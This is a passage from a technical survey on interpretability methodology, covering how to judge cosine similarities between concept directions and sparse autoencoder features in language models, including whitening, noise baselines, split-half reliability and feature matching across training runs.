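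2. The vector $M\gamma_W$ has a dot product of zero with the unembedding direction of every other concept in the set. Adding it to the final activation therefore changes concept $W$ and leaves the others alone, so it is a steering vector for $W$.
3. Assume that if one draws a token at random from the vocabulary, its dot products with the steering vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, gives little information about its gender. This makes $G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M G$ a diagonal matrix, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors.
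4. Set that diagonal matrix to the identity. Since step 1 gives $G^\top M = G^{-1}$, the covariance must equal $GG^\top$, which is $M^{-1}$.

The result is

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

which amounts to whitening with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. After this whitening, a concept's unembedding direction and its steering vector coincide.

Several assumptions are questionable. Step 4 uses the identity matrix for convenience. Any diagonal matrix with positive entries would satisfy the theory, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them. Step 1 requires thousands of mutually separable concepts. Step 3 treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely, however rare it is in text. The argument also applies only to the final activation, while most steering and SAE work uses earlier layers.

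Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that many concepts have no single-token pairs. For example, no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A pair can also be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead estimate directions from differences between activations.

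Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Under it, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb endings, overlapped. But the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. The causal inner product mainly corrected exceptions, such as the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which had large ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product of the two reflected the concepts' meanings. *When Language Representations Interact* later applied the same method to 28 pairs of languages in three models and found the language concepts largely separable.

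A steering experiment measures the same near-orthogonality again, so it is not independent support. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the final activation raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The change in log odds is the dot product of the steering vector with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Since the steering vector is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$, the dot product for "King" and "king" is the causal inner product of the gender direction with the capitalisation pair.

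### Orthogonality from whitening alone

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening and high dimension would produce much of this orthogonality for any set of concepts. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. In the paper's example, tokens *a*, *b* and *c* belong to an invented category, "bleggs", and *d*, *e* and *f* to another, "rubes". The blegg-to-rube direction is then $d + e + f - a - b - c$, and the direction from *a* to *b* is $b - a$. If the token vectors have unit length, the dot product of these directions is $-1 + 1 = 0$, although neither concept means anything.

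Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions already have cosines of about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues repeated an experiment from a later paper by Park's group, which had applied the same whitening to categories of animals. They found similar near-orthogonality with categories of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with an untrained unembedding matrix. They also found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although they expected them to point in the opposite direction.

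The joy example is the weakest of the three. A text can make words for both emotions more likely, and if the two can vary freely, the definition requires orthogonality. The random categories and the untrained matrix are harder to answer, because they show that near-orthogonality after whitening is not evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts.

The overlaps between related concepts could be better evidence, but some of them may come from shared words. Suppose one direction runs from "accept" to "accepts" and another from "accept" to "accepted". If all three token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the two directions would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract "accept". A fair test would compute the same concept directions, from the same word lists, in an untrained unembedding matrix and compare the results with those from the trained one.

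### Comparisons that need no inner product

Pairing an encoder vector with a decoder vector avoids the choice. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained an SAE for Gemma 2-2B with a penalty on the dot products between each feature's encoder vector and the other features' decoder vectors. The penalty was meant to discourage several features from representing the same concept. They are unsure whether it did, but it greatly reduced the number of features that never activate.

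Difference-in-means vectors have no encoder, but two of them can be compared by their ordinary or whitened cosine. The ordinary cosine measures how much they overlap as steering vectors, and it is a reasonable default in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. The whitened cosine shows whether a linear readout can separate the features on a given kind of text. If the two cosines differ, as they do for French and formality, reporting both is more informative than choosing one.

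## Deciding whether a measured cosine is large or small

With any inner product, a cosine of 0.3 can come from two unrelated features, two related features, or two noisy estimates of the same feature. Two reference values help distinguish these cases. The lower one is the cosine that unrelated features would have under the same procedure. The upper one is the cosine between two separate estimates of a single feature, which is below 1 because of noise.

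### Why random directions are too lenient a baseline

Researchers often treat a cosine as evidence that two directions are related if it is well outside the range for random directions, whose cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For example, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares text and image steering vectors in three models and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations (about 0.03).

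That threshold makes sense only if unrelated vectors spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, and activations usually don't. In the truthfulness study described earlier, nearly all the variance of 8,192-dimensional activations lay in fewer than 100 dimensions.

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the variance effectively occupies. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance $\Sigma$. Then

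$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

If $k$ components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is $k$.

The participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ also gives the spread of cosines between unrelated vectors. If two independent vectors have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2$. Each vector's squared length averages $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d$. The squared cosine is therefore about $1/\mathrm{PR}$ on average, so the standard deviation of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

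| Variance in a 4,096-dimensional space | Participation ratio | Standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| equal in all dimensions | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| 400 in 20 dimensions, 1 in the others | 45 | 0.15 |
| equal in 8 dimensions, 0 in the others | 8 | 0.35 |

A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero in the first row and less than one in the second.

The right $\Sigma$ depends on where the vectors come from. If a property makes no difference to the activations, its difference-in-means vector contains only sampling noise, and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. Directions for real but unrelated features may be concentrated in other dimensions or all share a common component, which the participation ratio doesn't capture. Measuring the baseline on data is safer.

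### Shuffled labels and unrelated concepts

To get a baseline for the cosine between features A and B, we can pool the examples with and without A, shuffle their labels, compute a new difference-in-means vector and take its cosine with B's vector. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the distribution of cosines to expect if A's labels were unrelated to the examples. Shuffling doesn't change the examples, the class sizes or the uneven variance.

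*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses shuffled labels as a control for steering. Vectors from the real labels moved behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, compared with almost zero for vectors from shuffled labels. Each comparison used only 20 shuffled vectors, so even a real value that exceeds all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 5%.

Shuffling can also leave part of the real direction in place. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns of this for examples that come in pairs, one with the property and one without, when the sign of each pair's difference is flipped at random before averaging. Each difference is the real difference $\Delta\mu$ plus noise, and random signs rarely balance exactly, so some of $\Delta\mu$ survives. As the number of pairs grows, the surviving part and the averaged noise shrink at the same rate, so more data doesn't help. If $\Delta\mu$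 is as long as the noise in a typical pair, half of the shuffled vectors have a cosine with the original vector above 0.56 in magnitude. Flipping exactly half of the signs avoids the problem because $\Delta\mu$ then cancels.

Even a clean shuffle of A's labels tests only whether those labels matter. To show that A is closer to B than other concepts are, we also need directions for unrelated concepts, built in the same way from similar texts, because most pairs of real concepts may overlap more than pairs with shuffled labels do. A later section describes such controls for moral concepts.

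In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) built such a set for GPT-J-6B. For each of 30 emotions and attitudes, such as happiness, jealousy and trust, they had another model write one-line stories in which one colleague did or did not show it towards another. Each concept had a vector for each direction between the two colleagues, which gave 60 vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space. A fifth of all pairs had a cosine above 0.6. Under the random-direction baseline, a cosine of 0.6 would be 38 standard deviations from zero.

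Debnath and colleagues then counted a concept as close to trust if its cosine with trust exceeded 0.6. Of 20 concepts from theories of trust, such as competence and reliability, 14 did, a much larger share than the fifth of comparison pairs above 0.6. But the comparison set isn't well matched, because half of its concepts are positive and half are negative, whereas nearly all of the trust concepts are positive. Only 49% of the comparison pairs join two positive or two negative concepts. If all the cosines above 0.6 came from these pairs, about 41% of these pairs would exceed the threshold. A set of positive but unrelated workplace concepts would be a fairer baseline.

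### When the reported cosine is the largest of many

Researchers often compare one direction with many others and report the closest match. The baseline should then be the largest cosine expected from comparing it with the same number of unrelated directions. With 200 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine in magnitude is typically 0.046. In the example with a participation ratio of 45, it is around 0.4, so a best match of 0.35 would be unremarkable.

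When the observed cosine is the largest one found in a search, we can account for the search by repeating all of it on every dataset with shuffled labels and keeping only the largest cosine from each. The p-value is then roughly the share of shuffles whose largest cosine is at least as large as the observed one. If the original search also covered several layers or token positions, the repeated searches have to cover them too. Alternatively, we can choose the match on one part of the data and measure its cosine on another.

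The same problem arises when cosines define a group. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, and used a clustering algorithm to group them by their cosines in Qwen3-8B. The 29 directions in the group for cooperation and compromise had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. Some of this gap is guaranteed, because the algorithm grouped directions with high cosines. But selection can't explain why the same 29 concepts had average cosines of 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 in Gemma-2-9B, because neither model was used for the grouping.

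### Two estimates of the same direction

A difference-in-means vector is the true difference between two class means plus noise from the finite sample. Two vectors computed from separate data contain different noise, so their cosine is below 1 even if they estimate the same direction. Split-half agreement measures this effect by taking the cosine between two vectors, each computed from a different half of each class's examples.

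Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the value to expect. The formula uses these quantities:

- $n$ is the number of examples in each class before splitting.
- $d$ is the number of dimensions.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations within a class, assumed equal in every dimension.
- $\delta$ is the length of the true difference $\Delta\mu$ between the class means.
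- $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ is the separation of the classes in units of that standard deviation.

The derivation has three steps:

1. Each half has $n/2$ examples per class, so a class mean has noise variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in each dimension. Subtracting one class mean from the other doubles this to $4\sigma^2/n$.
2. The noise in the two halves is independent and averages zero. The expected dot product of the two vectors is therefore $\delta^2$, the squared length of the part they share.
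3. The expected squared length of each vector is $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$, since the noise adds up over all $d$ dimensions.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives approximately

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

For $d$ = 4,096, $n$ = 128 and $\rho$ = 10, $\kappa$ is 12,800/4,096 = 3.125, and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 1.28) = 0.44. The classes are easy to tell apart because their means are 10 standard deviations apart along the true direction. But the squared length of the true difference is $100\sigma^2$, and the noise in each half adds $128\sigma^2$.

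Scherbakov and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. Vectors computed from eight stories with a concept and eight with its opposite separated new stories well. A random new story with the concept scored higher than one with the opposite 81% to 93% of the time. Yet two such vectors for the same concept, computed from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. A direction can therefore classify well without being stable enough to compare with others.

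Varshney checked the formula in 11 simulated settings, and the largest error was 0.0015. The formula also works when the variance differs between dimensions, as long as $d\sigma^2$ stands for the total variance. Uneven variance mainly makes the cosine vary more between random splits, so it makes sense to average over many splits.

Noise lengthens the measured difference and so inflates the estimate of $\rho$. With 256 examples per class in 2,048 dimensions, the uncorrected estimate of $\rho$ was 5.00 when the true value was 3, and 4.03 when it was 0.5. Subtracting the expected noise, $2d\sigma^2/n$, from the squared length before taking the square root brought these estimates to 2.99 and 0.44.

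Some contrasts are so strong that noise hardly matters. Varshney measured $\rho$ between 33 and 61, depending on the layer, for the contrast between harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 256 requests per class, the split-half agreement was 0.98 to 0.99. Varshney calls this agreement a "noise floor", although here it serves as the upper reference.

A cosine of 0.965 can be low when the upper reference, split-half agreement, is higher. Varshney computed a refusal direction from 89 requests per class in the original Qwen model and in a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.965. Split-half agreement within the compressed model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, so Varshney concluded that compression had rotated the direction. With 8-bit weights, the cosine was 0.9999, which is above the split-half agreement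 because both directions came from the same requests and shared most of their noise.

A cosine close to the upper reference is also informative. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify patients' diabetes risk and told them how costly each kind of error was. They obtained one direction by raising the stated cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and another by raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way. These changes should have opposite effects on the decision, but in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions was close to the split-half agreement. Those layers apparently represented the size of the number but not which error it applied to. In later layers the cosine fell to about 0.8.

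### Correcting a cosine for noise

Split-half agreement describes vectors from half the data, while the vectors that researchers compare usually come from all of it. Using all $n$ examples halves the noise variance, so two independent full-size estimates would have an expected cosine of $1/(1 + 2/\kappa)$. If $r$ is the split-half agreement, this equals

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

which is the Spearman–Brown formula from the theory of psychological tests. In the example, $r$ = 0.44 gives $R$ = 0.61. A full-size estimate has an expected cosine of $\sqrt{R}$, or 0.78, with the true direction.

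| n per class | ρ | Split-half agreement r | Full-sample agreement R | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 512 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The entries are for 4,096 dimensions. In general, the rule predicts an agreement of $kR/(1 + (k-1)R)$ for $k$ times as much data. Applied to the eight-story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, it predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for vectors from 128 stories, the same range they measured. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994.

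Noise reduces the cosine between different features in the same way. If the noise in the two vectors is independent, it leaves their expected dot product unchanged but makes both vectors longer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for correlations, and for directions A and B it becomes

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Suppose two features both have $R$ = 0.61 and their vectors have a cosine of 0.30. The estimated true cosine is 0.30/0.61, or about 0.49. Dividing by the split-half value of 0.44 instead would give 0.68, which is too high. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) divides by half-sample values in a study of correlations between properties of attention heads. It therefore treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a calibrated estimate.

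The correction magnifies random error along with the signal. In the first row of the table, where $R$ is 0.12, it multiplies every observed cosine by about eight, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.16. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* classes measurements with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and does not take a small correlation between them as evidence of no relation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) always reports the corrected value next to the raw one and notes that a corrected value above 1 means the correction's assumptions don't hold.

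Reliability has to be measured separately for each feature. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most steering vectors had a split-half agreement of at least 0.91, but agreement for the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 in two of the three models. A low cosine with one of those vectors may be due to noise.

### False similarity from shared material

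The correction assumes that the noise in the two vectors is independent. That assumption fails when a researcher subtracts the same baseline to compute both vectors, for example by comparing French texts and legal texts each with the same set of ordinary texts.

Suppose the three sets do not really differ, and each has $n$ examples. The difference-in-means vectors are then $e_A - e_0$ and $e_B - e_0$, where $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_0$ are independent noise with the same expected squared length $s$. In their dot product, only the $e_0 \cdot e_0$ term has a nonzero average, which is $s$. Each difference vector has an expected squared length of $2s$, so the expected cosine is about $s/(2s) = 0.5$, even though both vectors are only noise.

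If the baseline has $n_0$ examples and each of the other sets has $n$, the expected cosine is $n/(n + n_0)$. It falls to 0.1 when the baseline is nine times as large as each of the other sets, and rises to 0.8 when the baseline is a quarter as large.

The problem persists, in weaker form, when the features are real. Suppose two features have orthogonal true directions, with the same values as before ($d$ = 4,096, $n$ = 128 and $\rho$ = 10). In units of $\sigma^2$, each vector has a squared length of 100 from its feature and 64 from noise, and the shared baseline contributes 32 of the 64. The expected cosine is 32/164, or about 0.20, which is 12 times the standard deviation for random directions. Correcting for noise by dividing by 0.61 would increase the error, giving a cosine of 0.32. Using separate baseline examples for the two features removes the bias.

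More data doesn't help if the baseline differs from all the concepts in the same systematic way. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When every vector was computed by subtracting the mean of the same set of texts, the average cosine between concepts was 0.68 to 0.84, even when those texts were about general mathematics. The vectors shared a large component unrelated to any particular concept. Steering with them at high strength produced strings of words such as "So" and "Therefore".

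Gangloff instead subtracted the mean over all the concepts, which brings the average cosine to about 0 by construction. Centring also made the vectors more informative. Gangloff scored texts about one concept, such as groups, on the vectors for a more general concept that includes it and for an unrelated one. In one Qwen model, the probability of telling these two kinds of pair apart rose from 0.78 to 0.90 when centring replaced the general-mathematics baseline. However, the centred cosines depend on the chosen set of concepts, so adding many new concepts from one branch of mathematics would change them.

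Computing two directions from the same sources can also raise their cosine. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk simultaneously. Kuli replaced the model's audio output with recordings of ten speakers, so that it processed them as its own speech, and computed directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech, each relative to neutral speech. When the directions for two emotions came from different sets of five speakers, their cosines were about a third lower than when both came from all ten. Kuli concludes that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to shared speaker identity.

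That share is probably an overestimate. Separating the speakers also separates the neutral recordings, which removes the shared-baseline effect, and directions from five speakers are noisier than directions from ten. It is better to compare with the same emotion in the other five speakers, because both cosines then involve equally noisy directions with no voices in common. Across the two groups, angry speech had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprised speech, while happy speech had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprised speech. Only sadness was clearly distinct, as its cosine with its nearest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself.

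Removing the shared speakers leaves the directions for anger, happiness and surprise almost as similar as noise allows. This doesn't mean that the model fails to distinguish the emotions, since a linear probe at the same layer identified which of the three a recording expressed 68% of the time for speakers it had not been trained on, compared with 33% by chance. The three difference-in-means vectors mostly contain what is common to all three emotions.

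### Assistant directions in 31 languages

A comparison across languages shows how repeated measurements can rule out noise as an explanation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed an assistant direction for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Each direction is the mean activation when the model answers questions as itself minus the mean when it plays a role, such as a soldier or an alien. They used the same 30 roles and 50 questions in every language.

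| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| two English runs | 0.969 |
| Spanish and English | 0.911 |
| two Swahili runs | 0.886 |
| average of 30 languages with English | 0.743 |
| Swahili and English | 0.378 |

Swahili had the lowest cosine with English, and its estimate was also likely to be noisy. Yoo and colleagues kept only responses in which the model fully played its role, which were 82% of responses in languages with a lot of text on the web but only 38% in languages with little, such as Swahili. They therefore repeated the whole procedure for Swahili, and the directions from the two runs had a cosine of 0.886.

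Each run is a full-size estimate, so no Spearman–Brown correction is necessary. If the English and Swahili directions were the same, their expected cosine would be about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}$, or 0.93. Correcting the observed 0.378 for noise raises it only to 0.41, so more data would not remove the difference between the two languages.

The Spanish result is harder to interpret because Spanish had no repeat run. If the Spanish measurement were as reliable as the English one, the expected cosine for identical directions would be 0.97, and 0.911 would indicate a small difference. If it were only as reliable as the Swahili one, the expected cosine would be 0.93, and most of the gap between 0.911 and 1 could be noise.

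Repeat runs also can't reveal errors that affect every run in the same way. The selection of responses could have introduced such an error, but Yoo and colleagues found the same trend across languages when they used all responses. Translation could also have introduced one, because a language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them. Some of the distance between Swahili and English may therefore come from the wording of the Swahili prompts.

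## Measuring overlap across whole dictionaries of features

Comparing assistant directions across 31 languages gives 465 pairwise cosines. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million. A poor summary of them can make a dictionary full of duplicates look almost orthogonal.

### Summary statistics for one dictionary

The simplest summary is a histogram of all pairwise cosines. For random directions, it is a narrow bell curve centred on 0. A centre above 0 suggests that most features share a component, and a wider curve suggests that the features lie mainly in fewer dimensions. Near-duplicates form a thin tail close to 1 that is easy to miss, because 1,000 duplicates would be less than 0.001% of 134 million pairs. A logarithmic vertical axis makes the tail visible.

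The nearest-neighbour cosine is the largest cosine between a feature and any other feature in the dictionary. It gives one value per feature, and the average of these values is a single score for the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, ignore the signs of the cosines and call the result the mean maximum absolute cosine:

$$\rho_{mm} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{j \neq i}\,|\phi_i \cdot \phi_j|$$

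The score is 0 only if all the directions are orthogonal. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations built from known features, has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions and a score of about 0.15. Random directions would score about the same, because their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the largest of each direction's 16,383 cosines with the others is typically a little over four standard deviations from zero. This random baseline rises with the number of features and falls with the number of dimensions, so a score of 0.15 in another dictionary should be compared with that dictionary's own baseline.

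Ignoring signs makes sense for measuring interference, which can be negative. The signed cosine is better for finding duplicates in an SAE, because feature activations can't be negative, so two features with opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

An average can mislead, as an example with two dictionaries of 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions shows. One consists of random directions, and the other consists of 500 near-duplicate pairs, with a cosine of 0.98 within each pair and 0 between pairs.

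| Dictionary | Mean cosine | RMS cosine | Mean maximum absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| random directions | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.11 |
| 500 near-duplicate pairs | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.98 |

Every feature in the second dictionary has a near-duplicate, but only 500 of the 499,500 pairs are near-duplicates, so they barely change the mean. The RMS cosine doesn't distinguish the dictionaries either. The mean maximum does, but it can hide duplicates when they are less common. With 50 duplicate pairs and 900 random directions, it would be about 0.2, which could equally come from mild overlap among all the features. Plotting all the nearest-neighbour cosines is safer than reporting only their average.

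### Nearest neighbours in trained SAEs

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) plots these cosines for Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The nearest neighbours were much closer than they would be among random directions, but few were extremely close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour.

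Michaud and colleagues examined these features in one SAE with about 262,000 features. Every nearest neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not fire once across more than 250 million tokens. Since the pairs were not two active copies of the same feature, it makes sense to remove dead features before computing any of these statistics.

An SAE with 7,680 features for the image classifier Inception-v1 had a larger share of very close neighbours. The difference may come from the training penalty rather than the kind of model. The Inception SAE was trained with a penalty on the sum of its feature strengths, which is the same for two identical features at strength 0.5 as for one at strength 1. Gemma Scope instead penalizes the number of active features, so splitting one feature into two identical ones doubles the penalty.

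### Duplicates, splitting, absorption and tiling

Two live features with similar decoder vectors may be true duplicates, which fire on the same inputs. There are at least three other explanations.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A colour feature might become separate features for colour in different grammatical contexts. Zhang and Wang use the term sharding for features that write nearly the same vector but fire in separate contexts, like the pair for "the" and "whose" described earlier.

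In absorption, a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The lion feature's decoder vector can include both the "starts with L" and "lion" directions, so the SAE can reconstruct both with one active feature instead of two. If the two directions are orthogonal and equally weighted, the lion feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general feature's.

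In tiling, several features cover neighbouring stretches of one curved structure, such as a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs used more features, each firing on a shorter arc. If the features are evenly spaced, the cosine between neighbours is 0 with four features, 0.71 with eight and 0.97 with 24.

The decoder cosine alone can't separate these cases. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a decoder cosine of 0 and always fire together, even in SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly. They measure how far two features fire together with a cosine between their strengths:

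$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f_j^2]}}$$

This co-activation is 1 if the strengths are always proportional and 0 if the features never fire together. Suppose a feature splits into four parts that write the same vector, and each part accounts for a quarter of the original's mean squared strength. The parts have a co-activation of 0 with one another and $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5, with the original feature.

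| Pattern | Decoder cosines | When the features fire |
|---|---|---|
| duplicates | close to 1 | on the same inputs |
| splitting | often high | on separate inputs that one feature covers in a smaller SAE |
| absorption | moderate to high | the general feature is silent where the specific one fires |
| tiling | high for neighbours, lower further along the curve | on neighbouring stretches of the curve |

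The Gram matrix also helps identify tiling. Suppose features A and B have a cosine of 0.97, as do B and C. If the three lie in order around a circle, the two angles of about 15 degrees add up, so A and C have a cosine of only 0.87. If each feature is instead the same main direction plus a small unrelated part of its own, A and C also have a cosine of 0.97.

Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder vectors fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's firing positions were largely contained in the other's. They link separate firing to sharding and containment to absorption. But in Suvorikova and colleagues' absorption model, the general feature switches off wherever the specific one fires, so absorption can also produce separate firing. A smaller SAE in which the general feature still covers every case would help distinguish sharding from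 absorption.

Redundancy also varies across the features in a dictionary. Zhang and Wang ranked each SAE's features by their average share of total feature strength, then counted each feature's partners, meaning other features whose decoder cosine with it was above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many partners as the average active feature. An average over the whole dictionary therefore understates the redundancy of the features that contribute most to the reconstruction.

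It isn't clear how common tiling is in language models. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one frequent curved feature took up so much of an SAE with 100 million entries that the SAE found only 3 million of the features in the data. But in their toy experiments, when points varied in distance from the origin as well as direction, SAEs stopped improving after using about two features per dimension, one for each sign. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because features in real models vary in strength.

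### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same layer share an activation space, so we can compute cosines between their features directly. But the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so we first need to find which features correspond.

Maximum-cosine matching pairs each feature in the first SAE with the closest feature in the second. One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, usually by means of the Hungarian algorithm. The two can disagree when one SAE contains near-duplicates. Suppose A1 and A2 in the first SAE have these cosines with B1 and B2 in the second:

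| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Maximum-cosine matching assigns both A1 and A2 to B1, for an average cosine of 0.925. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. It pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 because their cosines total 1.20, compared with 1.15 for the other pairing. The average falls to 0.60. This drop shows that the second SAE has only one version of the feature, but A1 is no longer matched to B1, its closest feature.

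In practice the difference is usually small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) applied both methods to SAEs for GPT-2. Of the features matched by either method, 97.8% were matched by both.

One-to-one matching works poorly if one feature in an SAE corresponds to four in another, because it leaves three of them without a partner. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport. They give each feature a weight proportional to its mean squared strength, then distribute the weight of one SAE's features over the other's in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which is larger for less similar pairs. In their model of splitting, the original feature's weight goes to its parts in proportion to each part's mean squared strength. In a full dictionary, each feature's match also depends on the other features, so the result is harder to interpret.

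### SAEs trained from different random seeds

If SAEs found a unique set of features, training one twice should give the same dictionary in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

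By this criterion, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The threshold is far above the cosine expected by chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes an explicit comparison with chance by matching two random dictionaries of the same size.

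More training runs recover some of the missing features, but slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features have a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10.

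The shared fraction depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when the SAEs had more features or more active features per input, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 entries, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features, which may account for part of the drop.

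To estimate how reliably individual features recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the others contained a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with that feature's was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

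A feature found by one SAE can be missing from another because different sets of directions can describe the same activations about equally well. Suppose one SAE uses the three coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and another uses (2/3, 2/3, -1/3), (2/3, -1/3, 2/3) and (-1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets are mutually orthogonal and span the same space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so the SAEs share no features if a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7.

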